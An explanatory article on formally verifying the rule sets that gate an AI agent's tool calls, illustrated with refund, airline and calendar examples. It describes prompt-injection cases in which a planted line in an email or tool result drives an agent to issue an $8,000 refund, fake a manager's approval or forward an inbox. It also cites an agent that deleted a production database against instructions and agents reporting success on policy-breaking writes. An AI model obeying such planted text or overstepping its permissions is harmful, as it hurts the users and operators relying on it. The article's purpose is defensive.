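# Formal verification of the rules that govern an AI agent's tool calls and writes

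## What it means to check an agent's permission rules

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, mostly carried out by software, to establish that a system has a stated property. Chip makers have used it since the 1990s, but its use on AI agents is newer. For an agent, the proof covers the rules that determine which actions are allowed, not the AI model behind the agent.

Here, an agent is a language model that acts by issuing tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount of 80 dollars. A program around the model runs the function and returns the result, which the model reads before issuing the next call. This repeats until the task ends. Some calls only read data, such as looking up an order. Others are writes, which change something outside the model, for example by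 editing a record or file, making a payment or sending a message. Most of the worry is about writes, because some of them, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Software cannot always tell from a tool's description whether the tool reads or writes. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, allows labels such as read-only or destructive, and tools are considered potentially destructive by default. But under the standard the labels are only hints, so whoever sets up the rules still has to decide whether each tool writes.

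### A rule in the prompt and a rule in a gate

Many agents work under a written policy: no refunds above a limit, no changes to the cheapest tickets, ask the customer before cancelling. It is easy to put the policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. But the model then interprets the rules along with everything else it has read, and it may misinterpret them or lose track of them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and describes a coding agent that deleted a production database although its instructions clearly told it to change nothing.

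Better training lowers the rate of such failures, but it is doubtful that training could ever guarantee their absence. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that a planted sentence can imitate an instruction because the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the text of any document the agent opens all reach the model as one stream of tokens. They state this as a theorem, though they only sketch the proof, and the theorem gives an attacker only some non-zero chance of success, without estimating its size. Even a small, unknown chance is a problem for someone protecting a payment system.

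Tools often do not enforce the permission rules themselves. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline help desk from the benchmark τ²-bench. The help desk's cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, whatever the fare conditions. The tool returns no error, and the agent may well report success. In the same simulated airline, *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that between 37% and 66% of an unguarded agent's writes broke the policy, depending on how strictly one reads the policy's clause about customer confirmation.

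A gate is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and applies the rule set to each call. It can do this because a language model only produces text, and ordinary software has to turn that text into an action. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that the controls belong in that software. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns allow or reject. It calls no language model, so the same input always gives the same answer. The gate also doesn't take as input any persuasive email that may have swayed the model.

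### One refund, from proposal to payment

A shop might have a support agent that can issue refunds. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small rule for a refund tool, written in Cedar, a language AWS developed for writing permissions. The rule allows the call when the user is John and the amount is below 500 dollars. Suppose John works in support and asks the agent to refund a customer 80 dollars for a broken kettle.

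The model reads the request, looks up the order and issues a call to the refund function with the amount 80. The call is only structured text at this point, so no money has moved. The gate then collects the facts the rule needs. John's identity comes from his login token, which the model cannot alter, while the amount comes from the model's call. Both conditions hold, so the gate passes the call on and the refund function runs. The result goes back to the model, which uses it to reply to John. Bhattarai and Vu call these three phases propose, decide and execute.

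Now suppose the customer's email contained a hidden line asking for 8,000 dollars, and the model fell for it. The proposal looks as well formed as before. The gate compares 8,000 with 500 and sends back a refusal in place of a result. The model can apologise, try something else or give up, and the refund function never ran. (A hidden line asking for 499 dollars would have worked, since that call satisfies the rule.)

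John's rule is a permit, which lets matching calls proceed. A forbid blocks matching calls. In Cedar, the gate denies a call if any forbid matches, and allows it if at least one permit matches and no forbid does. If no rule matches, the gate denies the call. This is called default deny, and it blocks any tool that the rules don't cover. People often mistake exceptions for permits. "Forbid refunds unless a manager has approved" only exempts approved refunds from the forbid, so a permit must still match before the gate allows them.

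### Three questions that are easy to mix up

John's rule contains an error. AWS states the requirement as refunds of 500 dollars or less, but the rule allows only amounts below 500, so John cannot refund exactly 500 dollars. A gate cannot catch this error because it checks only whether the existing rules allow a given call. The gate makes this run-time decision on every call, which takes microseconds in the system that Yu and colleagues built.

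Finding the slip requires checking the whole rule set, which someone can do before the agent serves any customers. The check determines whether the rules give the wrong answer on any possible call. It tests a property, which is a statement about the rule set that should hold in every case, where a case assigns a value to every input to the rules. "John can refund any amount up to and including 500 dollars" is a property. The case where John is the user and the amount is 500 dollars is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the property fails. An administrator can look at a counterexample and see what went wrong without reading a proof.

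Rules that look fine individually can also conflict. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule blocks every refund that the first permits, so under these two rules no gold customer ever gets a refund. Someone reviewing decisions one at a time would see a series of denials, each correct under the rules.

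Behavioural testing measures how often the agent does its job properly. Reddy and colleagues ran a small model, gpt-4o-mini, five times on each of 50 airline tasks. Its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% when they put four gates in front of the tools. No analysis of the rules could have predicted that success rate, because stopping a wrong cancellation does not make the agent find the right answer. The runs also exposed a fault in the rules. One of the four gates was deterministic, but only about 5% of its rejections were correct.

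Sources use "verification" for different checks. Oracle, the software company, uses "formal policy verification" for comparing an agent's proposed actions with the rules, which is largely the run-time decision, and "offline policy analysis" for checking the rules themselves. In the older literature on rule systems, verification means checking the rules themselves. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, distinguishes verification by the kind of answer it gives, which is yes or no, whereas someone has to judge whether a pass rate on test cases is good enough.

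### How one proof covers every case

Suppose a rule set depends on two yes-or-no conditions, whether the customer has confirmed the refund and whether the amount is within the limit, which gives four possible cases. One rule permits a refund when the amount is within the limit. The other forbids a refund when the customer has not confirmed it. The property to prove is that no refund runs without confirmation.

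| Customer confirmed | Within the limit | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no | allow |
| yes | no | no | no | deny (nothing matches) |
| no | yes | yes | yes | deny (forbid wins) |
| no | no | no | yes | deny |

The rules allow only a confirmed refund, so the property holds. Working down the table is an exhaustive check, which means that a property that passes holds in every case the model of the rules can express.

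A shorter proof avoids checking the cases one by one. If the customer has not confirmed, the forbid matches, and a matching forbid always wins, so the gate denies the call. This argument does not depend on the amount, so it covers both unconfirmed rows. It does not depend on the permits either. With 28 more conditions, and any number of permits that read them, the table would grow to 2³⁰ rows, a little over a billion, but the argument would stay the same length. The programs that check real rule sets search for arguments of this sort automatically.

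If someone decides that small refunds need no confirmation and narrows the forbid rule to apply only above the limit, the third row changes from deny to allow. That row, where the amount is within the limit and the customer is not confirmed, is the counterexample. The new rule may be wrong, or the property may have been too strict from the start. A person has to decide which, based on what the shop wants.

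The proof does not refer to the language model, so it would hold just as well for a far better model, a worse one or a random generator of tool calls. This is its main attraction, since nobody knows how to prove much about the model. But the proof shows only that the rule set is correct with respect to the property, and the model may be as unreliable as ever. Oracle says explicitly that its kind of verification does not show that the AI model or the agentic system as a whole is correct. Bhattarai and Vu likewise describe their result as a guarantee about authorization: the model may still propose something terrible, and a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful email. The proof also assumes that every call passes through the gate and that the facts the gate receives are true, which has to be established separately.

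### Where the idea comes from

A gate is a reference monitor for tool calls. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's solution, the reference monitor. This mechanism compares every reference a program makes to data or to other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

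The requirement of smallness makes proof practical. Anderson faulted one commercial operating system of the day because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too big for anyone to examine completely. A set of refund rules may fit on a page, whereas a language model can have billions of parameters. Anderson also argued that if a team an organisation uses to attack its own system fails to break in, one can conclude only that the system's security is unknown.

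In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that agent builders still use. One is least privilege, which means that every program should run with the fewest permissions its job requires. A support agent that issues refunds, for example, doesn't need a tool that deletes customer accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend default deny, which they call fail-safe defaults, because a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon notices. The 500-dollar slip is harmless for this reason, since John would complain, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes access tends to let something through, and in normal use nobody may notice.

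Checks on the rules themselves came from medicine. Expert systems gave advice by applying if-then rules that specialists had helped to write, and one of them, ONCOCIN at Stanford, advised doctors on chemotherapy. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a program that took all the rules for one decision, tabulated every combination of values that their conditions could take, and looked for conflicting, duplicate and missing rules. In the paper's example, seven rules set the dose of one drug from three conditions, which gives eight combinations. Two rules set different doses for one combination, two rules duplicated each other for another, and two combinations had no rule. Suwa and colleagues wanted such a tool because even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors.

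Preece reports that people generally regard this program as the first of its kind, and that two of its successors, KB-Reducer and COVER, found faults in industrial systems already in use. Preece also cautions that a conflict or gap in the rules is suspicious, but the person who wrote them may have intended it. The same caution applies to agents. Under default deny, a gap is often deliberate because the normal way to block a call is to leave it without a permit.

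The same problem recurred on a larger scale in cloud computing, where whether a stranger can read a given file may depend on many rules at once. AWS built IAM Access Analyzer, a service that uses automated reasoning to verify such access policies, and describes its checks on agents' rules as an extension of that work. When an administrator attaches a rule set to an agent's gateway, AWS's software translates the rules into formulas and analyses them together. If it finds a logical error, the operation fails and the administrator gets a description of the fault.

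## Writing the rules so that a machine can check them

Suppose the shop with the refund agent wants three rules.

- R1: the gate does not allow an unconfirmed write.
- R2: the gate allows a call that a manager has approved.
- R3: the gate allows a call that is not a write.

A new employee could probably follow these rules, but software can't yet, because they don't specify which tools write, what counts as a confirmation, where the gate looks up a manager's approval, or what happens when two rules conflict. Settling these points produces a model of the rules that is precise enough for a program to check in every case. The model here needs only three conditions: w for "the call is a write", c for "the customer confirmed this call" and m for "a manager approved this call". The decision is a, "the gate allows the call".

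### Listing the tools and what they change

The first step is to list every tool the agent can call and whether each one writes, which sets the value of w. *Agent tool governance*, a feature of the software development platform GitLab, sorts tools into read, write and delete. By default, it lets reads run silently and asks the user before writes and deletes. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a program for running agents on a local machine, instead attaches a read-only flag to each tool.

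If someone marks the cancellation tool as read-only, w is false for every cancellation, so R3 allows them all and R1 never applies. No later analysis of the three rules would find this mistake, because the analysis assumes the list is correct. A tool that runs arbitrary commands may read or write depending on its arguments, so the safe choice is to mark it as a write.

The symbol w is sometimes too coarse, because it covers both changes to the agent's own notes and changes to a customer's address. A business that wants different rules for these has to record what each tool writes to.

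### A closed list of conditions

The next step is to set a fixed list of conditions that rules may use. Yu and colleagues define 34 for three customer-service domains. Each comes with code that computes it, a list of the arguments it reads and, where relevant, a list of the tools that can change it. The airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that forbids calling the flight-update tool when the reservation's cabin is basic economy. Because all the names come from fixed lists, a simple program can catch a rule that names a tool the airline doesn't have.

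AWS's *policy schema constraints* describe a vocabulary that software generates from the tools' declarations. If the refund tool declares its amount as an integer, the amount is an integer in the rules too, and a program can reject a rule that compares it with a word.

A closed list of conditions also limits what the rules can express. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on a simulated Slack workspace from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Their first list had no condition for whether the user had named the web address used in a call, and the resulting rules let 18.1% of the attacks succeed. They added two conditions and a check that each rule refers to an argument its tool has, and no attack succeeded. But the agent completed only 14% of its ordinary tasks, against 90% without a gate. Much of the work in that workspace uses links and channels that the agent finds by reading, and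 the stricter condition could not distinguish a colleague's link from one planted by an attacker.

A condition's definition can also be weaker than its name suggests. In the benchmark's travel tasks, one rule was meant to allow calendar entries only if the user had requested them, but its code checked only whether the user had requested any write. One user had asked the agent to send an email, so the rule also allowed an attacker's calendar entry. So c must mean that the customer confirmed the specific call being checked.

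### Where each value comes from

Letting the model fill in c and m, with an argument such as "confirmed: true" in the call, would be easiest, but it would make the gate depend on the model being right, which the gate exists to avoid. A planted sentence claiming that the manager has approved everything could cause the model to pass on that claim, and the gate would accept it.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, discusses a rule that a credit agent must not set a field called customer_consent_logged to true without explicit consent. Software can easily read this field, but the agent writes it, so the check would show only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented. Rhodes therefore accepts only fields that the surrounding infrastructure produces and the agent cannot write.

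Yu and colleagues take facts from the fields of real tool results and from the user's own messages, never from the model's statements. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agents' permission rules, similarly lets the agent request calls but not register values or issue approvals. In the shop, m should come from a system where the manager logs in to approve a particular refund. The customer's message can supply c, though a button is clearer. When a GitLab tool requires approval, the software pauses the agent and shows the user the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it.

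A customer's word is enough to confirm that they want a refund, but the agent has to look up account facts, such as whether they are a gold member. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instructs its judging model to accept a fact about eligibility only once a tool result confirms it, even if the user asserts it or tells the agent to assume it.

*Agenra* points out that even a trusted retrieval tool can return text that an attacker wrote. If the agent opens an inbox and the tool result includes "the manager has approved this", that text should not make m true. Structured fields, such as an order's status or a payment's date, are safer to read, but attackers may be able to influence these as well. For example, Yu and colleagues describe a rule that allows payments to accounts in the customer's transaction history. An attacker could add their own account to that history by sending the customer a small unsolicited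 payment.

The rules do not protect against such a false entry. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) evaluates each call against a finite database of facts about approvals, roles, file classifications and earlier events. The policy relies only on each fact's declared meaning, so whoever builds the system has to make sure the facts are accurate.

The shop must also decide how long a confirmation lasts. Yu and colleagues let each confirmation cover only one write, so the agent must ask again before retrying a failed write. They require this because an agent that retries on its own may drift from what the user approved. A shop could instead let one confirmation cover a list of changes that the agent has announced. The violation rates that Yu and colleagues found for the unguarded airline agent range widely because they depend on which of these two readings is used.

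### Two readings of the same three rules

With values for w, c and m, the rules can go into symbols, where ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then":

- R1: (w ∧ ¬c) → ¬a
- R2: m → a
- R3: ¬w → a

These rules can be read as three statements that must all be true, which restricts the combinations of w, c, m and a that can occur. They can also be read as instructions for computing a. R1 is then a forbid, R2 and R3 are permits, and the gate needs a policy for when they conflict. Under forbid-overrides, which Cedar uses, a matching forbid overrides any permit. Under permit-overrides, a matching permit overrides any forbid. The table assumes default deny for both.

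| Write (w) | Confirmed (c) | Approved (m) | All three statements true | Forbid-overrides | Permit-overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | only if the gate allows | allow | allow |
| yes | no | no | only if the gate denies | deny | deny |
| yes | no | yes | impossible | deny | allow |
| yes | yes | no | whether it allows or denies | deny | deny |
| yes | yes | yes | only if the gate allows | allow | allow |

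R1 and R2 conflict in the third row, where no value of a satisfies both. The customer has not confirmed the write, so R1 requires the gate to deny it, but a manager has approved it, so R2 requires the gate to allow it.

Even under the first reading, a solver can miss this conflict. If it only checks whether the three statements can all be true together, it will find that they can, because any read that the gate allows makes them all true. But together the statements imply that a manager never approves an unconfirmed write, and the shop didn't mean to claim anything about what its managers do. To find the conflict, the solver has to check whether every combination of w, c and m leaves at least one possible value for a.

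Under the second reading there is always exactly one answer. A permit matches when m ∨ ¬w holds, and the forbid matches when w ∧ ¬c holds. Forbid-overrides therefore gives

a = (m ∨ ¬w) ∧ ¬(w ∧ ¬c) = (m ∨ ¬w) ∧ (c ∨ ¬w) = ¬w ∨ (c ∧ m).

The gate allows every read, but it allows a write only if the customer has confirmed it and a manager has approved it. This is stricter than most people would guess from the three sentences. The gate rejects an ordinary refund that the customer has confirmed (fourth row), because no rule permits it. If confirmation should be enough, the shop has to add a permit for confirmed writes. Permit-overrides gives a = ¬w ∨ m, which doesn't include c, so R1 has no effect.

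Precedence hides the conflict in the third row without resolving it. Under forbid-overrides, the gate denies the call without reporting an error, but R2 is false as written because a manager approved the call. Under permit-overrides, R1 is false instead. Nobody at the shop has decided whether a manager's approval can replace the customer's confirmation. If it can, R1 needs the words "unless a manager has approved". If it can't, R2 should cover only approved calls that the customer has also confirmed. Either change removes the conflict, and both kinds of precedence then give the same answer in that row.

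Some systems use the order of the rules instead to decide which one applies. In Jin and colleagues' system, some fixed safety checks run first, and then the gate goes through the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. It would allow the approved but unconfirmed write if R2 were listed before R1, and deny it if the order were swapped. Their rules can also have a third outcome, a request for confirmation.

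The default matters as much. AWS uses default deny, whereas GitLab's settings let a tool with no rule at any level run without asking. In Jin and colleagues' system, a call that matches no rule runs unless its tool requires confirmation. Each of these systems could therefore treat the confirmed write in the fourth row differently. A model of the rules has to include the precedence, any ordering and the default to match the gate that will run.

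### From open-ended situations to finite values

Three yes-or-no conditions give eight cases, but a real tool call may contain an email of any length and follow almost any conversation. Checking every case requires replacing most of this content with a limited set of values.

One approach limits the actions an agent can request. Bhattarai and Vu define a finite set of action types, a type for each parameter, and the policy conditions that the gate applies. Their example for a research assistant has six action types: retrieve, read a document, summarise it, write to memory, send an email, and declassify, which moves information to a less restricted label. The model must choose from this list. If a planted instruction makes it invent a seventh action, the gate runs nothing because that action isn't defined.

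Parameters can still be open-ended, like the free text of an email body, so Bhattarai and Vu's rules check labels instead. Documents carry a label such as untrusted, internal or confidential, and an email may not include confidential material unless a declassify action came first. The rule depends only on the labels of the material that went into the email, not on its wording.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further by describing the whole situation in a fixed set of records. Each record describes the action, the task's permissions, the arguments, the history, the match between intended and actual targets, external destinations, or the stage of the task. Code computes some records directly, such as whether a tool deletes things. A language model fills in others by choosing from a fixed list of values. The rest combine existing records with "and", "or" and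 "not".

A payment could go to far too many account numbers to check one by one, so ActGov describes each number by its role and its origin. It lists ten roles, such as payment payee or calendar participant, and six origins, including "named by the user", "untrusted injected content" and "unknown", so an argument has at most 60 descriptions. A rule can then deny every payment whose payee came from injected content without mentioning any particular account, and a solver can search all the record values for a case that breaks a safety requirement.

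The simplification discards information. Two calls with the same records get the same decision, so the rules treat a refund of 80 dollars the same as one of 8,000 unless some record marks the limit. A bigger concern is that several important rules depend on where an argument came from, which a language model helps decide. Zhang and colleagues confine this model to choosing from the list, which limits the damage from a wrong answer. But if the model mistakes an attacker's account for one that the user named, the system will apply the rules correctly to a wrong record.

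This seems to have happened rarely in tests. With four models as the agent, attacks succeeded in none of the AgentDojo test cases and in at most 0.7% of those from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of the AgentDyn cases. The rules do not transfer well, though. One agent completed 60% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks under rules developed for that benchmark, but only 10% under rules developed for AgentDojo.

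### When a fact is missing

Sometimes a value that a rule checks is missing, for example because the agent hasn't looked up the order yet or a database is down. Whether the call is blocked then depends on how the rule is written. Yu and colleagues distinguish a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition holds, from a forbid, which blocks a call while its condition holds. If the value is missing, a precondition blocks the call, but a forbid silently lets it pass. "Block until the customer has confirmed" is therefore safer than "block if the customer has declined".

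A wrong argument name can have the same effect. A language model drafted some rules for Yu and colleagues in which a forbid rule checked an argument called "recipient", but the email tool's argument was called "recipients". The gate couldn't find the value, so it treated the condition as false and the rule blocked nothing.

One remedy is to make "unknown" an explicit value, as ActGov does, or to add it as a third truth value beside true and false. A model with only true and false can also handle missing records if its conditions are defined carefully. If c means "the records show that the customer confirmed", a missing record makes c false and R1 blocks the write. Similarly, a rule against refunds to frozen accounts should block the refund unless the records show that the account is not frozen. If the rule instead blocked refunds only when the records showed that the account was frozen, a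 missing record would let the refund through. When GitLab's rules service keeps failing, GitLab gives the agent no tools at all.

### Code or judgement

Code can compute some conditions exactly, while others require interpretation by a person or a language model. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed the policies of three agent benchmarks and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, mostly on a call's arguments. The other 33 concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, and common sense. Language models wrote most of one policy, for a medical assistant, and code could enforce a smaller share of it, 34 of 57 requirements. The 74% figure is therefore only a rough guide to what a real company would find.

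Rewording a requirement can make it enforceable in code. Under one airline policy, the agent must not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks, but the policy doesn't define what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's response is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this, but the rule would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay", and the airline would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

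Code that reads ordinary language can make odd mistakes. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the gate blocked the agent from deleting file 11, which the user had asked it to delete. The agent then deleted file 1, and the gate allowed this because the user's message contained a 1 as a list number. But a language model makes mistakes even on checks that code would do exactly. When Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge individual writes, it classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window.

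Rhodes tested whether four models could sort 832 conditions into those that code can settle and those that need judgement. For example, a rule may require someone to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If the model assigns "material" to code, the check may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all, and nobody will notice. The opposite mistake, sending the deadline to a judge, only wastes money.

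The models agreed almost perfectly on clear-cut cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o wrongly assigned to code 1% of the regulatory conditions that needed judgement, but 71% of those in the rules of a working credit agent. Rhodes suggests that agents' rules look mechanical because they mention field names.

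Even when all four models had to agree, they assigned 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions to code and were wrong about seven. Rhodes then had a model write a check for each condition, and accepted the check only if it read fields the agent can't write, responded to changes in those fields, and gave the same answer when the record was reworded. Only 20 conditions passed, three of them wrongly.

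The credit agent's rules included only 24 conditions that needed judgement, so the percentages are imprecise. Two of the models tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. A small reasoning model that Rhodes added later did even worse on the agent's rules, at 92%, but nobody has shown whether the strongest current models have the same weakness.

A shop with a few dozen conditions can have a person sort them once, before the agent starts work. Rhodes's problem is more pressing for firms that receive thousands of rules from regulators. A condition that needs judgement can still appear in the model of the rules as a yes-or-no value, with a person or a language model supplying the answer at run time. An exhaustive check can then prove what the gate will do with either answer, but not that the answer is right.

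## Choosing what to prove about the rules

A solver can check only the properties that someone has written down, and a rule set can pass one check and fail another. The shop therefore has to choose which properties to check before it runs the solver. The shop's three conditions give eight cases, few enough to work through by hand.

### Eight cases by hand

Substituting each case's values of w, c and m into the three rules shows which values of the decision a remain possible. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

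| w (write) | c (confirmed) | m (approved) | What the rules require | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | R3: a = 1 | allowed |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | R2 and R3: a = 1 | allowed |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | R3: a = 1 | allowed |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | R2 and R3: a = 1 | allowed |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | R1: a = 0 | denied |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | R1: a = 0, but R2: a = 1 | conflict |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | nothing | undecided |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | R2: a = 1 | allowed |

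The rules allow the call in five cases and deny it in one. The conflict is again between R1 and R2. The undecided case is a write that the customer has confirmed but no manager has approved. Most ordinary refunds probably fall into this case, so the gap may matter more in practice than the conflict. The conflict can also be derived with algebra instead of a table, which helps when there are too many conditions to list every case.

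### Why consistency comes first

A property follows from the rules if it has no counterexample, meaning no combination of values that satisfies all the rules but breaks the property. In the conflict case, no value of a satisfies all the rules, so this case can never supply a counterexample. The properties "the gate allows every approved, unconfirmed write" and "the gate denies every approved, unconfirmed write" therefore both follow from R1, R2 and R3, an instance of the principle that everything follows from a contradiction.

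The real gate has to return an answer, though, and under forbid-overrides it denies the call. The shop would then have "proved" a property that is false of its own gate. If the rules contradicted each other in every case, the solver would report any property as proved. The conflict check therefore has to come before the others.

Including the precedence in the model removes the logical problem but hides the disagreement, which someone at the shop should know about. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts Cedar rules from written requirements. If one requirement allows a request that another denies, the system sends the conflict back for review instead of letting forbid-overrides resolve it silently.

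### Seven properties worth checking

For any case, let P mean that a permit rule matches, F that a forbid rule matches, and A that the gate allows the call. Let B mean that the call is a write the organisation wants blocked, and G that it is a call the organisation needs to go through.

| Property | Exact statement | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | P and F never hold together | two rules demand opposite decisions |
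| No undecided case | P or F holds in every case | the author forgot a kind of call |
| No forbidden write allowed | A is false wherever B holds | a permit is too broad or a forbid too narrow |
| No dead or redundant rule | removing any one rule changes A in some case | a rule has no effect |
| No self-blocking rule | no rule blocks every tool that could satisfy it | the agent can never proceed |
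| Legitimate tasks still possible | A is true wherever G holds | the rules block necessary work |
| Revision no looser | wherever the new rules allow a call, the old ones did too | an edit grants a permission by accident |

B and G have to come from outside the rules. Vatsa and colleagues call the corresponding statements ceilings and floors. In their example, a musician shares an album through a web app. One ceiling is that only band members and the producer may download a track, and only if it isn't under embargo. One floor is that band members must be able to download any track that isn't under embargo. The rules may allow or deny any request that the ceilings permit and no floor requires.

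Without floors, a gate that denies everything would pass every safety check. The shop's rules under forbid-overrides have a milder form of this problem. They satisfy the ceiling "no unconfirmed writes" but fail the floor "every confirmed write goes through", and the counterexample is the undecided case. Suppose the shop fixes this by adding a permit for confirmed writes. The decision becomes

a = ¬w ∨ c,

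so the gate allows every read and every confirmed write.

The redundancy check now reports R2, the rule about managers. Removing it changes no decision, because confirmed writes go through without a manager's approval and R1 still blocks unconfirmed ones. Whoever wrote R2 presumably expected that approval to matter, so the redundancy suggests that the shop never resolved the conflict between R1 and R2.

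Someone also has to get the ceilings and floors right. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that static analysis, which examines rules without running them, can find conflicts and dead rules but can't determine whether a policy matches what the organisation intends. Vatsa and colleagues try to reduce this problem by having a person or a language model approve the requirements one small piece at a time. Their system's rules were equivalent to an independent reference policy in 178 of 200 test cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly.

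### The four anomalies of 1992

Several of these properties are much older than AI agents. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, sorted the faults of expert systems into four anomalies:

- Redundancy: removing a rule never changes the system's final conclusions.
- Ambivalence: from acceptable inputs, the system can infer a combination that its designers declared impossible, such as a student who is both an undergraduate and a graduate.
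- Circularity: some rules can trigger one another in an endless loop.
- Deficiency: for some acceptable input, the system reaches no final conclusion.

Ambivalence corresponds to a conflict, and deficiency to an undecided case. Circularity is close to self-blocking, although an agent's loop runs through its tools. For example, the agent can't look up a customer until it has authenticated them, and it can't authenticate them without the lookup. Preece and colleagues note that a loop is harmless if the user can supply one of the facts directly. Similarly, a login page would break the agent's loop by letting the customer authenticate without the lookup.

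The anomalies don't cover forbidden writes, legitimate tasks or revisions. Checking those requires comparing the rules with a list of what the organisation wants or with an older version of the rules.

Preece and colleagues add that an anomaly may be a symptom of a different mistake. Suppose one rule permits confirmed refunds within the limit and another permits all refunds within the limit. The narrower rule is redundant, but the likely mistake is a missing condition in the broader one. Deleting the redundant rule would remove the only sign of that mistake.

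The time these checks take varies widely. Looking for a conclusion that nothing uses takes time proportional to the number of rules, and comparing rules in pairs takes time proportional to the square of that number. The time for a complete search for gaps can grow exponentially. One rule base had 49 parameters with three possible values each, or about 2.4 × 10²³ combinations. COVER, a checker that Preece's group built, generated only about 11,000 of them because it combined only parameters that the existing rules connected. It may therefore miss a gap involving two parameters that no rule connects.

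### Comparing a revision with the old rules

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how a harmless-looking edit can remove access by mistake. A photo-sharing app has one long permit, which lets owners see all their photos and other users see public image files. A developer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private files. The comparison tool reports that the new rules are stricter, because the forbid also stops owners from seeing their private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the image-file permit makes the two versions equivalent.

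The faulty version would have passed a check that the revision is no looser than the original, so someone who only wants to tidy up the rules should check that the two versions are equivalent.

"No looser" is the more useful property for an agent whose permissions change while it works. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more. A solver compares each update with the current rules. Updates that only narrow the rules take effect automatically, while expansions need approval. In the paper's example, an attacker plants an email telling the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The model might add permission to send email, but the solver would classify this as an expansion, which the approver could refuse.

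In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval, and the defence cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The solver guarantees only that permissions don't grow without approval. An approver that accepts everything would make that guarantee useless, and the first set of rules could already be too broad. An update can also remove one permission and add another, so the safe course is to require approval whenever the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't.

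### Where the forbidden cases come from

An organisation that lists its forbidden writes from memory would probably miss some. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in fields such as aviation, is more systematic. It looks for harm that arises when parts of a system interact, even if each part works as designed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails.

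In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for a time that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, giving the appointment as the reason. Nobody attacked the agent, and each tool worked as intended.

The analysis begins with the people affected, here the user and the other attendees. It lists what each of them values and turns each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The attendees value timely news, so another is a late notice. The analyst then works out which behaviour could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes requirements against them. Finally, the requirements become specifications precise enough for software to check:

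- An email must not contain data that is private to anyone other than its recipient.
- After each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

These two specifications can conflict. The simplest way to prevent leaks is to block all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent probably has to list them to find the clash, so the block would also stop it from notifying anyone. Doshi and colleagues therefore sort flows of data and sequences of calls into four groups: those to block, those to require, those to allow without asking, and those that need the user's confirmation.

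They modelled the agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without any policies, the analyser soon found a sequence that leaked private data into an email. With the policies in place, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants. This second check was important because blocking every call would also have prevented the leak. This was a small feasibility study, and the search didn't cover longer sequences.

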